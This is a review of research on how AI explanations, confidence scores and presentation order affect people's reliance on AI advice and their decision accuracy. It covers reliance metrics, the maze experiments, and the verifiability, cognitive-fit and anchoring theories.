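# Explanations in human-AI teams: time pressure, task, context and user control

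## AI advice, its explanations, and how their effect is measured

In AI-assisted decision-making, an AI system recommends an answer, called the AI advice, and a person makes the final decision. Banks, employers, courts and hospitals use this arrangement for loans, hiring, bail and diagnosis, largely on the theory that a person can catch the system's mistakes. An explanation is any information accompanying the advice that is meant to tell the person why the AI gave it. Designers add explanations in the hope that people will follow advice when the grounds for it are good and reject it when they are bad.

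An AI system might suggest to an emergency doctor that a breathless patient has a blood clot in the lung, and list a long flight last week, a fast pulse and a swollen calf as reasons. Ahn and colleagues ran a trial of roughly this situation in South Korea, reported in *Impact of an Evidence-Based Large Language Model (LLM) Diagnostic Decision Support System*. They randomly assigned residents and specialists who had recently worked in an emergency department to three groups, one of which received AI support together with its rationale.

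Explanations may help a doctor diagnose more accurately, or they may only make the doctor accept the AI's suggestions more often, right or wrong. These effects are easy to confuse because a doctor who agrees more with a good system will usually also be right more often, but they can occur separately. *AI Consilium* (2026), a benchmark of AI second opinions in medicine, cites work by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations raised physicians' agreement with the diagnoses they were shown, even though the explanations contained a fair number of errors.

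Another question is whether the doctor remains in control. Actual control, the power to question, change or override what the AI proposes, differs from the sense of agency, which is the feeling of controlling one's own actions and their outcomes. A doctor could have either without the other, and a good diagnosis doesn't imply that the doctor had either.

### Forms of explanation

The task of deciding whether a hotel review is genuine or fake can illustrate all the main forms of AI advice and explanation, because so many experimenters have used it. The reviews come from a public collection in which paid crowd workers wrote the fakes. People working alone get about 55 percent right, according to *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Haduong and Smith, 2024). That is barely better than tossing a coin, so AI advice has plenty of room to help.

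Feature attribution shows which inputs most influenced the AI's advice. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) used a support vector machine, a fairly simple statistical classifier, to label reviews as "fake" or "genuine", and it was correct for 86 percent of them. A technique called LIME estimated how strongly each word had pushed the classifier towards either label. The screen highlighted the influential words, showing the direction of their influence and three grades of strength. On a medical scan, feature attribution produces a heatmap over the pixels.

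A system can instead show similar past cases. In an experiment by Lai and Tan, some participants saw example reviews and could compare the new review with them. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed this experiment. Counterfactual explanations describe what would have to change for the AI to give a different answer. For example, the classifier would have labelled a review genuine if it had not contained the word "luxury", or a bank's system would have approved a loan if the applicant had owed 2,000 euros less.

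Written rationales give reasons in ordinary sentences, and language models now produce most of them. Haduong and Smith had ChatGPT explain why a review was fake or genuine. Rationales vary widely in form. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, had GPT-4 write about the same radiology cases in three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no justification (63 words on average), a ranked list of five diagnoses with a short reason for each (209 words), and a step-by-step argument for one diagnosis (189 words). Some systems also attach citations so the reader can check the rationale against a guideline or a textbook.

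The last form is a stated probability. The screen might show an 82 percent chance that a review is fake, or the words "probably fake"; *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, notes that designers use both numbers and words. A probability gives the strength of the advice without a reason for it, but researchers test it alongside the other forms because it has the same purpose. It can vary from case to case, unlike the statement of the system's overall accuracy that Lai and Tan's participants saw.

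An explanation can be convincing without reflecting how the model reached its answer. In Haduong and Smith's study, for example, a separate classifier chose the label, and ChatGPT then wrote a rationale for it but could have justified the opposite label just as easily.

Some systems offer information but no recommendation. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) examines this design for emergency teams treating critically injured children. Measures of reliance do not apply to such systems because the team has no recommendation to follow or reject.

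### Agreement and accuracy

Reliance means following AI advice. Researchers measure it by what people do, and questionnaires are a poor substitute. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's stated willingness to rely on a system correlated only moderately with how often they followed its advice (r = 0.425) and accounted for about 18 percent of the variation in their behaviour. People can also follow advice they do not trust. Schemmer and colleagues give the example of a client who doubts the bank's adviser but concludes that following the advice is the best option available.

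Overreliance means following AI advice when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right. Appropriate reliance means following correct advice and rejecting wrong advice. A person who always did this would make no mistakes on a two-option task, no matter how inaccurate the AI was.

In an invented example, people decide 100 cases, each with two possible answers, and the AI is right in 70. Without explanations, they follow 56 of the 70 right answers and 15 of the 30 wrong ones. With explanations, they follow 63 of the right answers and 21 of the wrong ones.

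| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed (of 70) | 56 | 63 |
| Wrong advice followed (of 30) | 15 | 21 |
| Agreement with the AI (of 100) | 71 | 84 |
| Underreliance | 20% | 10% |
| Overreliance | 50% | 70% |
| Accuracy | 71% | 72% |

Accuracy counts the cases in which people follow right advice or reject wrong advice. It was 71 of 100 without explanations (56 + 15) and 72 with them (63 + 9). Agreement without explanations was also 71, but that figure adds the 56 to the 15 cases in which people accepted wrong advice. Explanations produced 13 more agreements, seven with right advice and six with wrong advice, for a net gain of one correct decision. A study of these cases would show a small success if it reported only accuracy and a serious failure if it reported only overreliance.

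The harm done by each kind of error determines which description matters more. If accepting a wrong answer does twice the harm of rejecting a right one, the total harm rises from 44 units to 49, even though accuracy has improved.

Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, supply a useful baseline for such figures. Suppose people cannot tell right advice from wrong and simply follow a fixed share of it. On a two-option task their expected accuracy is then

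accuracy = (share followed × AI accuracy) + (share rejected × AI error rate)

If an AI is right 70 percent of the time, people who agree with it indiscriminately in 71 percent of cases will be right about 58 percent of the time, and those who agree in 84 percent of cases will be right about 64 percent of the time. More frequent agreement, even if blind, therefore improves decisions whenever the AI does better than chance. In the invented example, people beat this baseline of indiscriminate agreement by about 13 points without explanations and by about 8 with them. Explanations made them slightly more accurate but worse at telling good advice from bad.

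People can reach the same accuracy while responding to AI advice in very different ways. Schoeffer and colleagues imagine people who follow half the advice of a 70-percent-accurate AI at random and are right half the time. Two kinds of explanation each raise these people's accuracy to 60 percent. With the first, they follow only 30 percent of the advice, all of it right. With the second, they follow 90 percent of the advice, and all the advice they reject is right.

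Something like this seems to have happened in Lai and Tan's experiment. Guo and colleagues report that participants who saw the classifier's label with randomly highlighted words did better than those who saw the label alone, and that those who saw genuine highlighting did better still. Random highlighting gives no reasons for the label, so the gain from it most likely came from participants agreeing more with a classifier that was better at the task than they were. The reasons in the genuine highlighting may also have helped, but comparing only genuine highlighting with none would have made the whole improvement look like their effect.

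The experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) is close to the invented case. Adding written rationales raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the rationales' effect on how often people followed advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice, and people overrode wrong advice about as often with rationales (37.7 percent) as without (40.0 percent). The paper warns against reading the gain as evidence that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

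The accuracy of a person working with an AI should be compared with the accuracy of each alone. Complementarity means that the two together are more accurate than either. In the example, the 72 percent scored with the AI's help beats the AI's 70, but the figures so far do not include people's accuracy without the AI. If they would have scored 75 percent by themselves, the AI makes them less accurate. Complementarity is a demanding standard. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, gave 70 clinicians written cases and a customised version of GPT-4. Clinicians scored 75 percent with conventional resources and 82 or 85 percent with the AI, depending on who gave an opinion first. The AI alone averaged 87 percent, which was not a statistically significant difference from the assisted clinicians. The AI clearly improved the clinicians'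 accuracy, but there is no sign that the two together were more accurate than the AI alone.

Better AI also makes the standard harder to meet. Schoeffer and colleagues calculate that a person working with a 70-percent-accurate AI can outperform it only by following more than 40 percent of its advice. With a 90-percent-accurate AI, the threshold is 80 percent, and there are far fewer errors to correct. Findings from experiments with mediocre AI therefore do not necessarily apply to a stronger system.

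### Advice-first and answer-first experiments

Experimenters present AI advice in one of two ways. In an advice-first study, the person sees the case and the advice together and then decides. In an answer-first study, the person gives an answer, then sees the advice and may revise.

Advice-first studies are closer to ordinary work, where few people write down their own judgement before seeing the AI's advice. Their weakness is that agreement is hard to interpret. If a doctor's decision matches a wrong suggestion, the suggestion may have caused the error, or the doctor may have been about to make it anyway. Schemmer and colleagues think the difference matters ethically as well as statistically. Researchers can observe it in individual decisions only with an answer-first study. With an advice-first study, they can still compare group averages with those of a separate group that works without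 AI.

The answer-first procedure also has drawbacks. People may stick to an answer once they have given it, and having to give one makes them think about the case in a way they otherwise might not. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found that 20 used an answer-first procedure or something like it, while four used advice-first (some used both). They included only studies that measured appropriate reliance, so the proportion does not describe the whole field. Still, much of the most careful evidence comes from a procedure unlike the one most users encounter.

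Schemmer and colleagues use the person's recorded initial answer to define two ratios. They exclude cases in which the AI's advice matches that answer, because those cases don't show whose judgement the person relied on.

Relative AI reliance = initially wrong answers that people correct after right advice ÷ all initially wrong answers that meet right advice

Relative self-reliance = initially right answers that people keep despite wrong advice ÷ all initially right answers that meet wrong advice

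Both should be as close to 100 percent as possible. A low first ratio indicates underreliance and a low second ratio overreliance.

Suppose people working alone would have been right in 60 of the 100 cases: 42 of the 70 where the AI is right and 18 of the 30 where it is wrong. Suppose too that they never change an answer that the AI confirms. In 28 cases, the AI is right and the person's initial answer is wrong. People correct 14 of these answers without explanations and 21 with them, so relative AI reliance rises from 50 to 75 percent. In 18 cases, the AI is wrong and the person's initial answer is right. People keep 15 of these answers without explanations and 9 with them, so relative self-reliance falls from 83 to 50 percent.

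Without explanations, people accepted 15 wrong answers from the AI, but they would have made 12 of those errors anyway. The AI therefore caused three errors without explanations, compared with nine when it gave them. The overreliance rate rose from 50 to 70 percent, but it includes the errors people would have made anyway, so it understates how much more persuasive the wrong advice became.

Schemmer and colleagues had 199 people judge 16 hotel reviews each, chosen so that half the AI advice was wrong. Explanations in the form of highlighted words raised relative AI reliance from 30 to 39 percent, a difference right at the usual threshold of significance (p = 0.05). Relative self-reliance fell from 72 to 69 percent, a difference well within chance. This appears to be the result designers hope for, more correction with no detectable loss of self-reliance, but each figure has a standard error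 of about three points, so self-reliance could have fallen by several points. Participants' accuracy with AI advice was not significantly different from their accuracy before they saw it, so they did not achieve complementarity.

In other experiments, the ratios have moved in opposite directions. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations with examples produced higher relative AI reliance than feature attribution did, but lower relative self-reliance than no explanation. The intervals around both differences were wide, from about one point or less to more than 20.

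Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, applied the ratios to 46 physicians answering dermatology questions with CORA, a system that cites its sources and is built on the language model Llama-4 Scout. The physicians' accuracy rose from 71 to 83 percent. They corrected 110 of 171 wrong answers when CORA was right and kept 31 of 48 right answers when it was wrong, so relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance were both about 64 percent. Both ratios varied with whether the physician thought that at least one citation supported CORA's answer. Relative AI reliance was 77 percent when the physician thought so and 34 percent otherwise, while relative self-reliance was 35 percent and 92 percent, respectively.

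Physicians accepted both good and bad advice more often when they saw the citations as supportive. The two self-reliance figures rest on only 23 and 25 decisions. The physicians themselves rated the citations, so whatever inclined them to see support may also have inclined them to change their answer. The association therefore does not show that the citations caused the changes.

Where the answer is a number, researchers usually turn to the weight of advice:

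weight of advice = (final − initial) ÷ (advice − initial)

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, studied pathologists estimating the percentage of tumour cells in an image. If a pathologist first says 40 percent, the AI says 60 and the pathologist settles on 50, the pathologist has moved 10 of the 20 points towards the advice, so the weight of advice is 0.5. A value of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. A negative value means they moved away from it, and a value above 1 means they moved past it. Rosbach and colleagues cite earlier research in which the average weight of advice was about 0.3, and a study of general practitioners assessing cancer risk with AI in which it was 0.54.

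Weight of advice is undefined when the advice equals the initial estimate, because the formula then divides by zero. Many researchers also trim values outside the range from 0 to 1, which hides cases where people moved away from the advice or went past it. More importantly, the measure captures how far people moved, not whether their estimates improved. Someone who moves from 40 to 50 has made a mistake if the true figure is 40 and has been too cautious if it is 60.

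Having clinicians answer first does not guarantee an independent second opinion from the AI either. In Everett and colleagues' trial, clinicians who answered first then gave their answers to the AI along with the case. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's supposedly independent list contained all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48 percent of the time when the clinician had gone first, and 3 percent of the time when the AI had. The AI probably anchored on what the clinician had written, so a doctor who takes the resulting agreement as confirmation is partly relying on their own initial answer.

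### Differences between measures

Researchers define these terms differently. Overreliance can mean accepting any wrong advice. Schemmer and colleagues define it as giving up a right answer for a wrong one. For Schoeffer and colleagues, people over-rely when their overall rate of agreement with the AI exceeds its accuracy. By that definition, the people in the example over-rely both without explanations (71 percent agreement with an AI that is right 70 percent of the time) and with them (84 percent agreement). Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 16 reported accuracy, 13 overreliance, 8 underreliance, 10 relative AI reliance and 9 relative self-reliance.

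This probably explains some of the disagreement between studies. Schemmer and colleagues list five earlier studies that tested feature attribution on individual cases. Two found that it helped appropriate reliance, two found that it hurt, and one found that it made no difference. The studies also measured the effect differently, and some looked only at wrong advice, where any increase in agreement counts against the explanation.

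None of these measures captures control. Raees and Papangelis found that studies of reliance rarely measure loss of agency or skill. An agreement rate of 84 percent could come from users who check the advice carefully or from users who don't check it at all. Interviews can provide some of the missing information. A trainee general practitioner in *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, a German interview study, uses language models for further diagnostic ideas and says, "I let myself be inspired, but I don't let myself be persuaded." The trainee may well be right, but testing the claim would require a record of what the trainee thought before the model answered.

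## Theories of when an explanation helps

Researchers have several theories about why some explanations help people catch an AI's mistakes while others only make its advice more persuasive. The cost-benefit and verifiability theories come from research on AI advice. Cognitive fit began as a theory about graphs and tables, and anchoring as a theory about how people estimate numbers. The theories overlap a good deal but lead to different predictions about hard or urgent decisions.

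### The cost of checking

On the cost-benefit account, people decide, perhaps without noticing, how much effort a piece of advice deserves. They can accept it unchecked, which takes almost no effort, solve the problem themselves, or check the AI's answer. They check when the expected gain exceeds the effort. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, think this explains many disappointing results. In earlier experiments, checking the explanation often took about as much effort as doing the task, so the explanation gave people no new reason to check. For example, someone guessing the calories in a photographed meal could estimate the total directly or check the AI's figure for every ingredient and add them up.

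A simple calculation shows how the trade-off works. Suppose the AI errs in 20 percent of cases and reading the explanation catches 60 percent of its errors. Reading then catches an error in 12 percent of cases, and it is worthwhile when

cost of an error > (reading time × value of a second) ÷ (AI error rate × share of errors caught)

If an explanation takes 12 seconds to read, reading it is worthwhile only when an error would be worse than losing 100 seconds (12 ÷ 0.12). If it takes 3 seconds, the threshold falls to 25 seconds. A deadline that doubles the value of each second doubles both thresholds. The table also includes a more accurate AI and gives all thresholds in seconds at their ordinary value, without a deadline.

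| | No deadline | Deadline doubles the value of a second |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrong in 20% of cases, 12-second explanation | 100 | 200 |
| AI wrong in 20% of cases, 3-second explanation | 25 | 50 |
| AI wrong in 5% of cases, 12-second explanation | 400 | 800 |
| AI wrong in 5% of cases, 3-second explanation | 100 | 200 |

When a mistake wastes 150 seconds and the AI is the less accurate one, both explanations are worth reading without a deadline, but only the short one is worth reading under the deadline. Time pressure should therefore make people abandon long explanations first. The account also implies that people will check less as AI improves. Overreliance is measured only on the cases the AI gets wrong, so it could then rise even while the total number of mistakes falls.

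The calculation leaves out the work of correcting an error once the user catches it. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) simulates users who solve a task alone, accept the AI's answer or verify it. It counts the effort of correcting a wrong answer as part of the effort of verification. If a correction takes 60 seconds, the thresholds of 100 and 25 rise to 160 and 85.

Harder tasks take more effort to solve alone. People who see only the AI's advice can check it only by solving the task themselves, so they should accept it more often as tasks get harder. An explanation that is quick to check spares them most of that effort, so it should reduce overreliance most on hard tasks.

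Telling people how accurate the AI is would not remove the problem. In the formal model in *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), people who mind effort at all accept advice more readily, even if they know exactly how good the AI is. Higher stakes shrink the effect, but it disappears only if people don't mind effort.

### The maze experiments

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the account on 731 online participants, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI recommended an exit and was right 80 percent of the time, close to the 83.5 percent that people achieved alone in pilot tests. Easy mazes were 10 by 10 squares, medium ones 25 by 25 and hard ones 50 by 50. The explanation highlighted the AI's route on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, its route crossed a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the error.

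The first study had 340 participants. Half saw only the recommended exit, and half also saw the route. Among people without explanations, overreliance was higher in medium mazes than in easy ones. Showing the route made no detectable difference in easy or medium mazes, but it reduced overreliance in hard ones. The researchers had expected a reduction in medium mazes too.

They report the reduction as 1.74 in hard mazes (95 percent interval 0.89 to 2.76) and 0.92 in medium ones (−0.31 to 2.08). These figures appear to be log-odds. If so, the highlighted route cut the odds of accepting a wrong answer in a hard maze by a factor of nearly six. But the two intervals overlap considerably, and different people did the hard and medium mazes. The study is therefore good evidence that explanations helped in hard mazes, but weaker evidence that they helped more there than in medium ones. In an exploratory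 analysis, explanations also made people more accurate in the hard mazes.

In the second study, 170 new participants received the route in words ("left, left, up, right, down"), and the researchers compared them with the 170 who had seen it highlighted. Overreliance was higher with the written directions in both medium and hard mazes, and no lower than with the advice alone. People could use the directions to check the AI's route, but following them square by square was laborious.

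A small exploratory study then made the AI's errors in hard mazes more obvious. For 16 people, the route stopped at the wall the AI had wrongly crossed. For another 15, it continued beyond the wall in blue, and none of them accepted a wrong answer. Those 15 people each faced only three wrong recommendations, 45 in all, so the true rate of accepting wrong answers could still be several percent.

In the fourth study, 114 participants solved some hard mazes for a bonus of 1 cent per correct answer and others for 50 cents. They overrelied on the AI less when the bonus was 50 cents, and highlighted routes again reduced overreliance.

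The last study, with 76 people, measured how much participants would give up for an explanation. They chose between 100 credits for a maze with advice alone and a smaller payment, at first 50 credits, for a maze with advice and an explanation. The smaller payment fell each time they chose the explanation and rose each time they refused it, until they had almost no preference between the two options. They gave up about 17 more credits for an explanation in medium mazes than in easy ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted route than for written directions. These amounts were small, since a credit was worth at most a tenth of a cent.

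The experiments support the theory, but under conditions that favor it. Every wrong answer came with a visible flaw, which real AI explanations rarely provide. The researchers had also begun with a different task, answering questions about Wikipedia text, with one paragraph in the easy version and five in the hard version. Highlighting the answer seemed to have little effect, so they stopped well short of the planned number of participants. Many people had skimmed the five paragraphs for key words, and the researchers concluded that the hard version was not hard enough. That is plausible, but they decided it after seeing the results. To use the theory to predict which real tasks will benefit, researchers need a way to measure effort in advance.

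### Verifiability

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation helps only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. They compare the maze to NP-complete problems, a class of mathematical problems whose solutions are slow to find but quick to check. For example, it can take a very long time to colour the points of a network with three colours so that no connected points match, but anyone can check a finished colouring link by link.

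Explanations of the same form can differ in whether they let a person verify the AI's answer. If an AI answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence saying so in a trusted encyclopedia, the reader can confirm the answer at once. If it labels a film review positive and highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects, the reader can confirm very little, because the review may still be negative overall. Similarly, an emergency doctor whose AI flags a possible blood clot can check that the patient's calf is swollen, but the swelling does not establish that there is a clot.

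Fok and Weld support the argument with a table of 29 tasks from published experiments. They judge that the explanations allowed verification in five of the tasks, and the person and the AI achieved complementarity in all five. The teams fell short of complementarity in 21 of the other 24 tasks. In the remaining three, they achieved it equally well when the person saw only the AI's advice and its confidence.

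This clean split deserves some suspicion because Fok and Weld presumably knew the results when they classified the explanations. In two of the studies, people received written rationales while answering multiple-choice questions about long texts. Fok and Weld count the rationales as verifiable in the study that succeeded, where people could interact with the AI, and as unverifiable in the one that failed. The interaction may well have made the difference, but we can't confirm that from the table.

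The argument explains why feature attribution so often helps less than expected. An AI can reach a wrong answer for a believable reason, so the highlighted features look reasonable. It can also reach a right answer for a bad reason, which may lead people to reject good advice. Even people who avoid this mistake still have to solve the problem themselves.

On this account, it matters much less whether an explanation describes the AI's actual reasoning, at least for a single decision. An explanation is useful if people can check the answer with it and useless if they can't, whether it is a rationale invented afterwards or an exact list of a model's numerical weights. Even if ChatGPT's rationales for another classifier's verdicts on hotel reviews described the classifier perfectly, a reader still couldn't use them to tell whether the reviewer had stayed at the hotel.

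The verifiability of a hard task depends mainly on the gap between the effort of solving it and the effort of checking an answer. Fok and Weld imagine a maze with three exits, where the task is to find the exit with the shortest route. They expect that showing the AI's route to its chosen exit would not help much, because another exit might be closer, but that showing the shortest route to each exit would. Nobody had tested this when they wrote, but a test would separate difficulty from verifiability well. Even in the ordinary maze, a valid route proves that an exit is reachable, but an invalid one doesn't prove that it is unreachable.

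Some decisions can barely be verified when they are made. No explanation can confirm that a borrower will repay a loan or that a released prisoner will not reoffend. Expertise matters too, since people must know enough to recognise a correct solution. Fok and Weld draw here on older research about how one member of a group convinces the others, which lists time among the requirements. A rushed doctor may therefore only be persuaded by an explanation that, with another minute, they could have used to check the AI's advice.

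In the reading-time calculation, verifiability corresponds to the share of errors caught. If a 12-second explanation helps readers catch 5 percent of the AI's errors instead of 60, the threshold rises from 100 seconds to 1,200. If it helps them catch none, reading it is never worthwhile, whatever the stakes. The two accounts are therefore compatible, but verifiability limits the effect of rewards, because paying people to study an explanation more carefully will not improve their decisions if the explanation cannot help them catch errors.

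Good verification can also make a poor AI useful. Fok and Weld give the example of a person who classifies 80 percent of images correctly when working alone, and an AI that is right 10 percent of the time. If the person can always recognise the AI's right answers and otherwise relies on their own judgment, their accuracy rises to 82 percent (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80).

### Cognitive fit

Iris Vessey proposed cognitive fit theory in 1991 to explain why studies of graphs and tables conflicted. The theory holds that people perform best when the format of the information matches the task. Graphs suit spatial tasks such as comparing trends, and tables suit symbolic tasks such as looking up an exact value. TheorizeIt's *Cognitive fit theory* quotes Vessey as saying that with a good match there is "no need to transform the mental representation" to solve the problem. If the match is poor, people have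 to convert the information first, which takes effort and makes mistakes more likely.

The maze experiments illustrate this, although Vasconcelos and colleagues attributed the results to effort in general. Finding a route is a spatial task, so the highlighted line matched it, whereas people had to translate each word of the written directions into a movement. For a symbolic task the advantage should reverse. A doctor checking whether a patient's potassium is above a cut-off needs the number, and a coloured chart would only make the check harder.

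People's preferences are a poor guide to which format fits a task. Participants in Vessey and Galletta's *Cognitive Fit* (1991) preferred tables to graphs overall, and the researchers advised designers to study the task instead of catering to individual managers' wishes. The same caution applies to surveys that ask users which AI explanation they prefer.

A hard task leaves people less attention for converting information, so a mismatch should do more harm there. Urgency should have a similar effect, but it may also favour pictures in general. In doctoral research on interruptions, Speier noted that people under stress rely on readily available visual cues, and expected that graphs might then work better than tables on some tasks, regardless of fit. If that holds for AI explanations, a heatmap could work better than a sentence in an emergency, even when the sentence would work better without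 the urgency.

Vessey's theory of cognitive fit has limits when applied to AI. *Adaptive cognitive fit* (2022) points out that the theory predates the variety of displays and data that people now work with. A more basic problem is that it concerns how easily people use information, and the graphs and tables it dealt with did not recommend an answer. An AI can present a bad reason in an ideal format. The theory predicts that people will absorb the reason quickly, but not whether they will notice that it is bad.

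### Anchoring

In a 1974 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and asked people whether the number of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel. People then estimated how many there were, and their estimates were too close to the wheel's number. Tversky and Kahneman concluded that people start from an initial value, the anchor, and adjust too little.

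Epley and Gilovich (2006), in *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic*, found that people adjusting from an initial value, or anchor, tend to stop at the first plausible value unless they are able and willing to look for a better one. Dual-process theories describe this as fast, intuitive thinking that slower, deliberate thinking fails to correct. AI advice could easily work as an anchor. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) treats it as one and predicts that people in a hurry will stop adjusting sooner. Hard cases should have a similar effect, because more answers seem plausible, so people can stop close to the AI's answer.

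Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, express the bias mathematically. Suppose a person has to predict whether a student will pass or fail a course:

odds of passing = (evidence ratio)^α × (AI ratio)^β × (prior ratio)^γ

The three ratios measure how strongly the student's record, the AI's output and the person's prior belief each favour "pass" over "fail". Someone who weighs everything correctly has exponents of 1. An anchored person gives the AI too much weight, which corresponds to a β above 1.

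In an invented example, the record favours "fail" by 3 to 1, the AI predicts "pass" and is right 70 percent of the time, and the person had no prior leaning. With correct weights, the odds of passing are 7/3 × 1/3, or about 0.8, so the person overrules the AI and predicts failure. If β is 2, the odds are about 1.8 and the person follows the AI. In this model an explanation is part of the AI's output, so an anchored person also gives it too much weight, and a persuasive explanation could deepen overreliance even when it is easy to read.

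Anchoring is well established, but the factors that strengthen or weaken it are less certain. FORRT, a project that tracks replications, lists two attempts to repeat parts of Epley and Gilovich's work. One found that warning people about anchoring did not change how far they adjusted. The other confirmed anchoring but advised caution about the factors thought to affect it, including mental load. Rastogi and colleagues provide some direct evidence that time pressure matters. Their 47 participants rejected planted wrong advice 48 percent of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67 percent when they had 25.

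Researchers also disagree about whether people adjust at all from an anchor they are given, such as an AI's answer. In *Are adjustments insufficient?* (2004), Epley and Gilovich argued that people adjust from anchors they generate themselves and know to be wrong, but not from uncertain ones that others provide. Later work suggests that people do adjust from provided anchors. In *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment* (2018), Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues asked people a question that suggested an early or a late time, then had them predict when a commuter's bus would leave. Participants had no deadline, but depending on the condition, they lost points for each second they took, for each minute of error, for both or for neither.

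When people lost points for errors but not for time, they adjusted 44 percent of the way from the anchor to the correct answer. When they lost points for time but not for errors, they adjusted 24.5 percent of the way. The researchers analyzed data from 43 participants and excluded 17 others, mostly for misunderstanding the task. Simmons, LeBoeuf and Nelson (2010) also found that incentives increase adjustment from anchors that others provide.

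### Sensible choice or bias

The cost-benefit account explains overreliance as a sensible choice, while anchoring accounts traditionally explain it as a bias. If people are choosing sensibly, designers should make checking easier or give mistakes greater consequences. If advice distorts judgement as soon as people see it, designers may need to delay it or make people think before they accept it, which is called cognitive forcing.

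Accepting advice that turns out to be wrong can be reasonable. Fok and Weld imagine a person who is right 60 percent of the time and an AI that is right 99.999 percent of the time. The person should follow the AI when unsure, even though this will occasionally mean accepting a mistake. Fok and Weld would therefore judge reliance by whether the AI was expected to do better than the person, not by how each case turned out. Less extreme cases occur in real experiments, such as the one in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, where the AI was right 75 percent of the time and overriding it was more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one.

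A choice can be sensible for the person making it and still bad for others. An online worker who earns a cent per maze has little reason to trace a long route. A tired doctor who skips a 12-second explanation saves time, but the patient suffers most of the harm from a mistake.

Lieder and colleagues offer a partial reconciliation. They propose that people adjust from an anchor until further thought is no longer worth the time, so anchoring may be a reasonable use of limited mental effort. Their results fit this view, but they tested only two levels of each cost. They acknowledge that people might instead switch between one fast and one slow way of thinking, as dual-process theories propose. Distinguishing the two explanations would require raising the costs in many small steps and checking whether adjustment changes gradually or jumps.

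A deadline alone cannot show whether overreliance is a choice or a bias, because both accounts predict that hurried people will accept more wrong advice. Raising rewards does not settle the question either, because people who anchor on the advice also adjust further from it when more is at stake. The evidence on rewards is also mixed. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports experiments in which people asked for AI advice less often when money was at stake. In one experiment, access to the advice lowered accuracy whether or not money was at stake. In the next, the stakes improved accuracy among people who had access to the advice.

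A better test would make checking almost effortless and mistakes serious, give people unlimited time, and compare them with a group that never sees the advice. If overreliance is a choice, people who see wrong advice should then make no more mistakes than the comparison group. If it is a bias, they should still lean towards the AI's answer. The 15 people who saw the blue routes come closest to these conditions, and their perfect record favours the cost-benefit account. But a route that changes colour at the AI's mistake makes the error hard to miss, so anchoring would have had little chance to affect their answers.

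Another test would vary when people see the AI's answer. Everyone would study the same case for the same time, with the same explanation and reward, but half would see the answer before studying the case and half afterwards. Because checking would take the same effort and bring the same benefit in both groups, the cost-benefit account predicts little difference between them. Anchoring predicts that people who see the answer first will accept more of the AI's mistakes.

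## Laboratory experiments on different tasks and forms of explanation

The cost-benefit and verifiability theories both predict that an explanation improves decisions only when people can use it to check the advice. Most experiments relevant to this prediction used lay participants with no deadline. A simple measure of how well people tell right advice from wrong is the share of right advice they follow minus the share of wrong advice they follow. This gap is zero when they follow both equally often. In the invented example of 100 cases, the gap fell from 30 points without explanations (80 − 50) to 20 with them (90 − 70), even though accuracy rose by a point.

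### Explanations compared with confidence scores

By 2020, several experiments had found that people decided more accurately when an AI explained its advice. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that in nearly all of these experiments, the AI would have been more accurate without the person. In one experiment on fake hotel reviews, people scored 51 percent alone and 75 percent with the AI's help, but the AI scored 87 percent by itself. When the AI is that much more accurate than people, anything that makes them agree with it more often will look like an improvement.

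Bansal and colleagues therefore picked questions on which the AI was only about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 crowd workers for three tasks and ended up with about 100 in each condition. Some workers judged whether each of 50 beer reviews was positive or negative, and others did the same with 50 book reviews. The rest answered 20 logic questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT), an American entrance exam, each with four possible answers. The AI, a language model called RoBERTa, was right on 84 percent of the reviews and 65 percent of the logic questions. In pilot tests, people working alone had scored 87 percent on the beer reviews, 85 percent on the book reviews and 67 percent on the logic questions.

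Everyone who received advice also saw the AI's confidence score, so the experiment tested what explanations added to that score. For the reviews, the explanations were highlighted words or phrases. No program at the time could write a reasonable explanation of an LSAT answer, so the researchers took explanations of the right answers from a preparation book and cut them to two sentences at most. For the wrong answers, they wrote supporting arguments in the same tone.

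Advice with a confidence score produced complementarity on all three tasks. On beer reviews, for example, people reached 89 percent with this advice, compared with 82 percent alone and 84 percent for the AI. Adding explanations made no significant difference on beer, books or logic. On beer reviews, people who also saw the words on which the AI based its verdict scored 88 percent.

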